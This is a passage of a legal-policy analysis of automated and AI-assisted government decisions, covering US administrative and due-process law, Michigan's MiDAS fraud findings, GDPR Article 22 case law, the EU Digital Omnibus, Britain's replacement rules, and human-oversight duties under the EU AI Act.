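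This duty is very hard to enforce. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a court may question officials about their thinking if there is a strong showing of bad faith or if they left no findings that explain the decision. In 1974, a federal appeals court refused to let food-supplement makers question a new head of the Food and Drug Administration who had approved a set of complicated rules within about two weeks of taking office.

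An official who relies on a model's summary is in much the same position as Wallace was when he relied on his subordinates. If the summary leaves out a crucial medical record, as VA's blood pressure sheets sometimes did, the veteran has a better chance arguing that the decision did not account for that record than that the rater never opened it.

Computer logs could change this, because nobody would have to question the rater. An agency would probably reply that the logs reveal its officials' thinking and are just as protected. Agencies may also not keep the logs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not in itself create federal records. Whether an output is a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in making a decision, and agencies may destroy some "transitory"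 records once they no longer need them. The guidance, which dates from August 2026 according to Graham's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), does not cover what agencies must keep for lawsuits. But most people learn that they have a reason to sue only after the decision, when the agency may already have routinely deleted the logs.

### Reasons

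Courts are stricter about explanations. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the standard example is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the requirement because it expected people to detach the belts. It never explained why it did not require airbags alone, and the Supreme Court sent the decision back. An agency must examine the relevant evidence, address the obvious alternatives and explain how the facts support its choice, whether it is making a rule or repealing one.

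This kind of review suits AI fairly well, because judges don't need to understand a subject to notice that an agency ignored something important. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* recommends borrowing it for that reason. The paper also points to the related rule that an agency must give its true reasons and may not invent better ones afterwards.

Courts have already applied the Administrative Procedure Act to predictive models. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit threw out parts of a rule on truck drivers' working hours because the agency had not let the public comment on the method behind its crash-risk model and had not explained parts of that method. An agency that based a rule on a vendor's secret model would face the same objection.

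Language models raise a different problem because they can write a fluent justification for almost any result, whether or not it matches what produced the result. There is little to object to if an official reads the justification, agrees with it and adopts it, since officials have always signed text that their staff wrote. But if the official only signs it, the decision can still survive in court even though no person ever held the reasons it gives. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived. However, the challengers there had emails and testimony showing what officials had been doing, and courts usually exclude that kind of evidence under the *Morgan* cases.

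### Due process and the scores that teachers could not check

The government may not take a person's property without due process of law. Benefits can count as property, and in *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009) a federal appeals court extended this to veterans still applying for disability payments.

How much process a person is due depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits and argued that the government should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed:

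- how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure gets it wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost because most of these cases depended on written medical reports, he could respond in writing, and he could later have a full hearing and recover any missed payments.

The test does not require a human decision-maker. The Court was concerned with errors across the general run of cases, so a very accurate program could justify less procedure than a careless office. But automation also weakens the government's usual objection about cost. If software saves VA most of the labour of deciding claims, VA can better afford to have a person review the refusals.

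Houston's school district used a program from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, and the teachers' own expert could not reproduce the scores. The district declined to correct mistakes in a teacher's data because doing so would require rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

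In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores and so could not effectively contest a dismissal based on them. The judge accepted that SAS, the company that calculated the scores, could keep its trade secrets, but said the district might then have to give up its policy of using the scores to dismiss teachers. He rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too irrational for any government to use. The district settled within months, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify and paying $237,000 in legal fees.

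One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and a trial might have gone differently. The teachers also won only a right to check the calculations. A district could respect that right by publishing its formula and data, and still dismiss teachers by formula.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants had told the agency with what their employers had reported, and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking. A missing reply or the wrong answer produced a finding of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

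The state first reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. In a later, wider count, 85% of 40,195 such findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure precisely what the people contributed. But with 44% still wrong, involving staff was not enough to make the findings reliable.

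The state stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and agreed to review past ones in a 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit. It refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), nine years after MiDAS started, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages for violations of the state constitution's due process clause. The state then agreed to pay another $20 million.

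MiDAS fails the *Mathews* test on any reading, because people stood to lose their wages, most of the findings were wrong, and having someone check that the accused person had received the questionnaire would have cost little. A clerk who followed the same script would also have violated due process, but automation let the agency do it to 40,000 people in two years.

### The White House rules on high-impact AI

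Lawsuits like these come after the harm. The main attempt to prevent it inside the federal government is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Known as M-25-21, it replaced a similar memorandum from the Biden administration. OMB still listed it in late June 2026, with no successor.

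Most of the memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it sets conditions for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that some uses, including deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants, are high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use is not high-impact.

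For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight "suitable" for the use. People harmed by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The agency may rely on an existing appeals process, so a veteran who can already appeal a rating might gain nothing new.

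An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the memorandum's requirements that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB, publish a summary of it and renew it every year. Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are small, temporary pilot projects that the officer certifies. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it doesn't cover most of VA's fully automated survivor payment system, though it may cover the part that reads scanned documents. It probably wouldn't have covered MiDAS either, to the extent that MiDAS ran on fixed rules.

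The veteran also cannot enforce any of this. OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so only people in the executive branch can insist that agencies follow it.

### What agencies have reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required practices to their high-impact uses or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports uneven compliance. Veterans Affairs reported compliance for 90 deployed uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The State Department listed two high-impact uses without saying how anyone could appeal. The Energy Department relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, so it no longer had to apply the practices to them. Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update. Waivers were rare, perhaps because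 relabelling a system is simpler than getting a waiver.

US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). They classed about 12% of the total as high-impact. Another 110 uses fell into a category presumed to be high-impact, but agencies decided that they did not qualify, often because they judged that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, says that it can be very hard to judge whether AI is a principal basis. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, a much easier question that would cover far more systems.

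The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, widened the gap in August 2026 with *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which advises agencies on which hiring tools count as high-impact. OPM wants to speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average according to its *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. On this view, AI that assesses applicants and recommends some of them is usually exempt.

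OPM has a point, since an official who really does all that has made the decision. But the exemption depends on the review being genuine, and an exempt agency does not have to do the testing, training and monitoring that would help show whether it is. Under OMB's own text, a use can also be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. Agencies may also lack the reviewers. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that in October 2026 an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a person in the loop "untenable".

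### Drafting rules and redacting records

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that it had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Most of the limits above would barely restrict this. The department's leaders would still issue the rule, so the arrangement would satisfy the limits on subdelegation and the Appointments Clause, and the *Morgan* cases would shield them from questions about how closely they had read it. Individuals have no due process right to a hearing on a general rule, and drafting regulations is not on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

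The department must also give reasons for a rule. It must publish its proposal, consider the public's comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can reject the rule if the explanation misstates the evidence or leaves out an obvious alternative. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) cites former federal officials who warn that courts may overturn actions tied to AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. There is a real risk that a court would overturn a rule based on a careless draft, but a competent draft would probably survive even if nobody at the department had thought about it.

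Agencies also use AI to handle requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation of tools that automate redactions. The Interior Department uses Microsoft's, the Justice Department uses some from Veritone, and Customs and Border Protection is acquiring one from Google.

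The law is unusually demanding when an agency uses software to redact requested records. The requester can sue, the agency must justify what it withheld, and the judge decides the matter without deferring to the agency. If an official cannot explain why the software redacted a paragraph, the agency will probably have to release it. But this protection works only for people who sue, and requesters who cannot see what was redacted may have little idea whether a lawsuit is worth the trouble.

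## When does European data protection law forbid a decision made by a machine alone?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, forbids a decision made by a machine alone if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on an individual. It allows such a decision if a contract requires it, a statute authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. The rule binds companies and most public bodies, and the people affected can enforce it, which they cannot do with the White House memorandum on high-impact AI. Its weak point is that it covers only decisions made "solely" by machine, so it stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision.

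### What the rule covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court of Justice of the EU, whose rulings on EU law are final, reads the term broadly.

Any software, however simple, can count as automated processing. Unlike the White House memorandum, Article 22 does not exempt programs that follow fixed rules, so it would have covered Michigan's fraud findings. The article also covers profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or work.

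In joint guidelines completed in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities gave examples of legal effects and of similarly significant ones. A decision has legal effects if it cancels a contract, denies someone housing benefit or refuses them entry to a country. Decisions about credit, jobs, medical care or university places can have similarly significant effects. Targeted advertising usually doesn't, though the authorities thought it might if a company kept advertising high-interest loans to people already in financial trouble.

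The wording covers favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. A European copy of VA's system for survivors' claims, which can approve claims but not deny them, would apparently still need an exception. Germany has addressed this in insurance with a law that lets insurers automate decisions that grant customers' requests.

### When a machine may decide

An organisation can rely on the contract exception if the automated decision is necessary for making or performing a contract with the person. Data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so automation doesn't qualify if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. They give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, which might qualify because it may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without software.

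EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore allow such decisions in almost any field, much as Congress can under the nondelegation doctrine, but courts in Europe can check whether the safeguards are adequate.

Explicit consent is the remaining exception. Consent must be freely given, and few people can safely refuse employers or benefit offices, so they can rarely rely on it.

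Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in. If it relies on a statute instead, the person gets whatever protection that statute provides. These safeguards usually apply only after the machine has decided, and only to people who ask, so a rejected loan applicant who doesn't ask for a human is left with the software's decision.

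Health data, ethnic origin, religion and some other sensitive information get extra protection. Software may decide alone using such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. The veteran's claim for high blood pressure depends on medical records, so a European office that wanted to fully automate the decision would probably need a statute.

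### A prohibition or a right to object?

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only lets people object to them. If it only lets people object, a bank can automate every loan decision and bring in an employee for the few customers who complain. If it prohibits the decisions, the bank needs an exception before it automates any of them.

The text of Article 22 offers some support for the weaker reading, that it gives people a right to object. The article refers to a "right", and it comes after the rights to see, correct and erase one's data, all of which people have to invoke. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued for this reading on such grounds in a 2021 article.

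The data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition rather than a right to object, and the article's structure supports that reading. The article makes an exception for explicit consent. People who have consented to an automated decision are unlikely to object to it, so the exception would rarely matter if the rule applied only to people who object. Such a rule would also fail to protect the many people who never find out that software decided their case. The Court of Justice settled the question in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case, when it called Article 22 a prohibition in principle that applies without anyone having to invoke it.

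### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Under the authorities' guidelines, a decision is solely automated unless human involvement is meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

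The European test depends on practical control, which is close to the opposite of the US Supreme Court's approach in *Consumers' Research*, where an agency's approval was enough "regardless of how freely given".

The best-known application of the test concerns drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber closed after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers asked Uber to explain the decisions and argued that Article 22 forbade them. Uber answered that specialists in Kraków, Poland, had investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A district court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, accepted this explanation in March 2021.

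The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the human role was little more than symbolic, since Uber had not shown what the Kraków staff knew, how qualified they were or what they did in each case. Nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court ordered Uber to explain how its system had reached the decisions, with a penalty for each day of delay. In October 2023, a Dutch court found that Uber owed €584,000 for failing to comply properly.

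Uber lost largely because the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows the rules, and Uber had little evidence of human review. In the United States, someone challenging a federal agency would have to overcome the *Morgan* cases, which protect officials from questions about how they reached a decision. The European approach gives companies a reason to record what their reviewers do, but also a reason to make those records look good, and a court may find it hard to tell from them whether a review was careful.

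### A credit score can be the decision

The *SCHUFA* case closed another loophole in the rule, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the formal decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score and erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

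The regional data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, and the woman sued. The Wiesbaden court that heard her case found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low. It asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice said yes, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It took the elements of Article 22 in turn:

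- "Decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about somebody's creditworthiness.
- SCHUFA's calculation is profiling, and no person takes part in it.
- The score affects the applicant significantly, because a low one nearly always leads to a refusal.

The court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA could say that the bank decides, and the bank could say that one of its employees does. The applicant would then have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which knows how the score works, and the bank couldn't give one because it doesn't know.

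SCHUFA's score could still be legal under one of the exceptions, even though it counted as a decision. Germany had a statute on credit scoring that might have qualified. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the statute, and the Court of Justice left that court to decide whether it qualified.

The judgment also leaves open how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 99% of people with low scores presumably does, but this is much less clear at 70%, or if an employee really weighs the score alongside other factors. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. Lenders have an obvious interest in saying so, so a court would have to look at what they do.

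The reasoning in *SCHUFA* can also apply when one organisation both produces an estimate and acts on it. Austria's employment service had software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its advisers used the estimates to sort people into groups that received different amounts of help. Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that the estimate itself could be an automated decision if it largely determined a person's group, and sent the case back for a closer look at how advisers used the estimates.

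If that is right, Article 22 can apply to a recommendation that officials almost never change. Suppose a European benefits office bought a model that proposed disability ratings, and staff accepted 99% of them. A signature on each file would not be enough to show that a person had made the decision. But a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous here as it was in the FCC's case, and the Court of Justice has not said how to resolve that ambiguity.

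### What counts as an explanation

People cannot contest a decision they don't understand, so the GDPR also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found she was not creditworthy enough. She spent years trying to find out why. The Austrian authorities ordered the agency to tell her more, but the city office responsible for enforcing the order decided the agency had already told her enough.

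The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. It may be acceptable to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. She might be told, for example, that an extra €300 of monthly income would have got her the contract.

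Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company may not withhold the information on that ground alone. It must give the material it considers secret to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The court also found that an Austrian rule conflicted with the GDPR because it generally denied access where this would reveal a trade secret. The teachers in Houston got much less information, since the judge there let the software company keep its secrets.

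The phrase "actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet* could cause problems for organisations that use language models. Under that ruling, a fluent justification for refusing a phone contract would not be an adequate explanation if it did not match the real basis for the refusal, although the customer would probably be unable to detect the mismatch.

### What the rule leaves out

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about individuals. If a government let software set interest rates, choose the site of a new hospital or write a regulation on aircraft safety, nobody would have a claim under Article 22, even though such decisions can affect millions of people. Companies have no rights under it either. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and a separate directive with its own rule on automated decisions governs the police and criminal courts.

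Article 22 also does not cover decisions in which a person takes a real part, even if that person does not improve them. If Michigan's staff had authority over the fraud findings they took part in and used it, even badly, Article 22 would not have covered those findings. Other parts of the GDPR still apply, such as the duties to process data fairly and keep it accurate. Organisations must also assess the risks in advance if they use extensive automated evaluation to make serious decisions about people, even when those decisions are not solely automated.

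### Fines and orders

Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks Article 22 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also order it to stop. Individuals can complain to a regulator, go to court and claim damages, and non-profit organisations can act for them. Each country decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies, so a benefits office may face an order but no fine.

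The fines so far have been well below the maximum. Italy's regulator has been the most active, mainly against food delivery companies whose software rates riders and assigns their shifts. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, a subsidiary of Glovo, €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. It fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024, after an investigation that began with the death of a rider in a road accident. Foodinho had sent the dead man an automated message saying it was closing his account for breaking its terms. All these fines also covered other violations.

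German regulators have fined financial companies that rejected credit card applications automatically and would not properly explain why. Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 in 2023, and Hamburg's fined another company €492,000 in 2025. By comparison, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Part of the reason for the gap is probably that an illegal data transfer is much easier to find than a human reviewer who approves automated decisions without examining them.

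### The attempt to loosen Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and technology laws. A separate omnibus for the AI Act moved faster and got the Council's final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

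The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which no longer mentions a right. Under it, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the same three exceptions as before applies. This change might have made little difference in court, because a rule that allows something only in three cases still forbids it in all others. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chambers of labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also describes the amendment as replacing a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

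The change to the contract exception was more important. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Today, a bank with plenty of loan officers has to show why software must decide alone when an employee could do the job. Under the proposal, the employee's availability would not count against the bank. If several automated systems worked equally well, the bank would have to pick the least intrusive, but it would not have to compare them with a human decision. Any lender has to make some decision before it lends, so it is hard to see what "necessary" would still have ruled out.

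The Commission's stated aim was legal certainty, and business had a reasonable argument for the change. An employee could in theory make almost any decision that software makes, so under a very strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would almost never apply. A customer who wants a small loan approved in seconds may not care that an employee could have approved it days later. The authorities' guidelines already partly address this concern because they accept automation where human review would be impractical. The Commission could have written that allowance into the law and kept some pressure on companies to justify making decisions without human review.

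EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. This seems plausible for credit and employment, where a contract is nearly always in prospect, but less so for public benefits, which rarely depend on one.

The member states' February 2026 draft in the Council deleted the change and left Article 22 as it was, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed the deletion. Business groups disliked the Council's broader retreat. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, described it as a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules"). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*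 (2026) complained that much of what remained of the GDPR reforms had moved into explanatory passages and regulators' guidance, which are not binding in the way the articles are.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU published it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents but mentions no change to Article 22, which suggests the deletion survived. However, the campaign group noyb argues in *AI* that another clause in the Council's position would let companies use personal data for AI with almost no limits.

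The European Parliament still had no position in late October, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it has one (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. On 19 November, a year after the proposal, a coalition of campaign groups was still urging legislators not to sacrifice people's rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form in early December 2026, and the Commission's version could return if Parliament asked for it.

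Another part of the Omnibus could affect Article 22 without changing its wording. The applicants in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*, like the Uber drivers, first asked a company for their data. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse such requests, or charge for them, if people abused the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A driver who wants his job back arguably has another purpose. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The Council's February draft was milder because it required companies to demonstrate abusive intent. But it also treated overly broad requests as excessive, and people who don't know how a system works can hardly avoid making broad requests.

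### Britain's replacement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. A British lender no longer needs to show that a contract requires automation or that the customer agreed to it. It can rely on its own legitimate interests if these outweigh the customer's.

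In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. The older restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records, so the veteran's claim would still be hard to automate fully in Britain. For most other decisions, Britain has replaced limits on who may decide with safeguards that apply afterwards. This is simpler for companies and may work well for customers who notice a mistake and have time to complain.

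The European Commission apparently did not consider this a serious loss of protection. In December 2025 it renewed its finding that British law protects personal data about as well as EU law does, which lets data continue to flow freely between the EU and the UK.

The Act improves on Article 22 in one respect, by defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But the Act also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to decide either way whether quickly approving a model's output is enough.

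## What must a human overseer be able to do under the EU AI Act?

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand it, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. The developer must build the system to allow this, and the organisation using it must appoint someone with the competence and authority to do it. The Act does not generally require the overseer to make or even see each decision. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most public uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

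Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a particular person. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as products, much as older EU laws regulate lifts and medical devices, and many of its duties apply before anyone uses the system to make a decision. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, has the heaviest duties, and the deployer, who uses it, has fewer.

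### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can qualify as high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as the AI in a surgical robot, if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Or the provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III, which is how most government systems would qualify.

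Annex III covers eight areas, including hiring, education and credit. These five matter most for public decisions:

| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Benefits and public services | Assessing who is eligible for essential benefits or services, including healthcare; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them |
| Policing | Assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim, offending or reoffending; polygraphs; judging the reliability of evidence; profiling people during investigations |
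| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; assessing the risk a person poses; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people |
| Courts | Helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts |
| Elections | Influencing the result of a vote or how people vote |

The elections entry is unusual because the systems it covers don't take over any official's decision. They are meant to influence how people vote, such as a chatbot that promotes a candidate or an app that matches people with parties. The entry doesn't cover software that schedules rallies.

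Annex III's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, although the Commission can add uses and, under certain conditions, remove them. The list omits much of what governments do, so software that drafted regulations, divided up a budget or chose a hospital site would not be high-risk under it. The Act also covers only systems that "infer" how to produce their output, which excludes most programs that follow rules written by people. The VA's survivor payments system and much of Michigan's MiDAS would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers software of any kind.

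The main guide to borderline cases is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). National authorities will probably start from the guidelines, although the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

According to the European Commission, human review does not affect whether a use is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. A system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is on the list even if a case handler decides, and the provider cannot change this by requiring human involvement. The AI Act still applies when a person takes a real part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR and the US guidance on federal hiring stop applying, or mostly do.

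Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it in instructions, contracts and advertising. If a company markets a general-purpose model for everything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the model as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the model assessing benefit claims. If the company has consistently ruled them out and a benefits office adopts the model for them anyway, the office takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. An office could take on these duties without noticing, for example if staff who had a chatbot for drafting letters began asking it whether claims looked valid.

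### How far a "preparatory" tool can go

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the words that Data Protection Report (2026) quotes. The provider must show that the system is meant to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
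- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people, in the GDPR's sense of the word, can never use the exemption.

Suppose a European office handled the veteran's claim for high blood pressure. As the European Commission interprets the Act, software would be exempt if it translated the claim, turned scanned documents into text, sorted them into fixed folders and marked exact duplicates. It could also answer a case handler's factual questions, such as how old the claimant is. It could summarise the medical reports too, as long as the handler had to review the relevant information in them before deciding.

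The exemption ends when the software starts to evaluate the case. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" is not exempt, because it influences what the handler reads. A tool that flags claims as possible fraud is not exempt either, even if a person then investigates, because the flag can delay or suspend a payment. A chatbot that lists the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but one that answers legal questions about a particular claimant's eligibility is high-risk.

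The same rule applies to tools for judges. Software that only extracts the facts from a batch of similar claims is preparatory, so it is not high-risk. If it also finds matching precedents and suggests text for the judgment, the whole system is high-risk, because the Commission assesses connected components together. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the high-risk classification by splitting one recommendation among several AI agents that each did a trivial task.

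The summariser is the hardest case. Errors in VA's blood pressure sheets, which were summaries of this kind, led raters to wrong decisions despite a written warning to search the file themselves. The Commission would apparently exempt such a tool because the handler must check the reports, but that safeguard failed at VA. The test is whether the system affects the substance of the decision, and a summary that omits a crucial reading can plainly do that. But the provider applies the test before anyone has used the system, so the provider must judge by how staff are supposed to work.

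No authority has to approve the exemption. The provider writes down its reasoning, registers the system in an EU database and can start selling. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, can later disagree and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

If a machine's role in the veteran's claim grew in stages, the most important step under the AI Act would be from summarising to recommending, because all the high-risk duties would then apply at once. Letting the recommendation take effect unless a rater objected, or letting the system decide alone, would not move it into a higher category. A change the provider had not planned for might require a new compliance check.

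### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text in force since July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers risks from foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. A provider that can foresee hurried staff approving everything therefore arguably cannot design the system assuming that they will read carefully.

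Paragraph 3 requires the safeguards to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a tool that proposes disability ratings might have a button for rejecting a rating and come with an instruction to have a second rater re-examine one claim in twenty.

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

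- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives information or recommendations to people who decide;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

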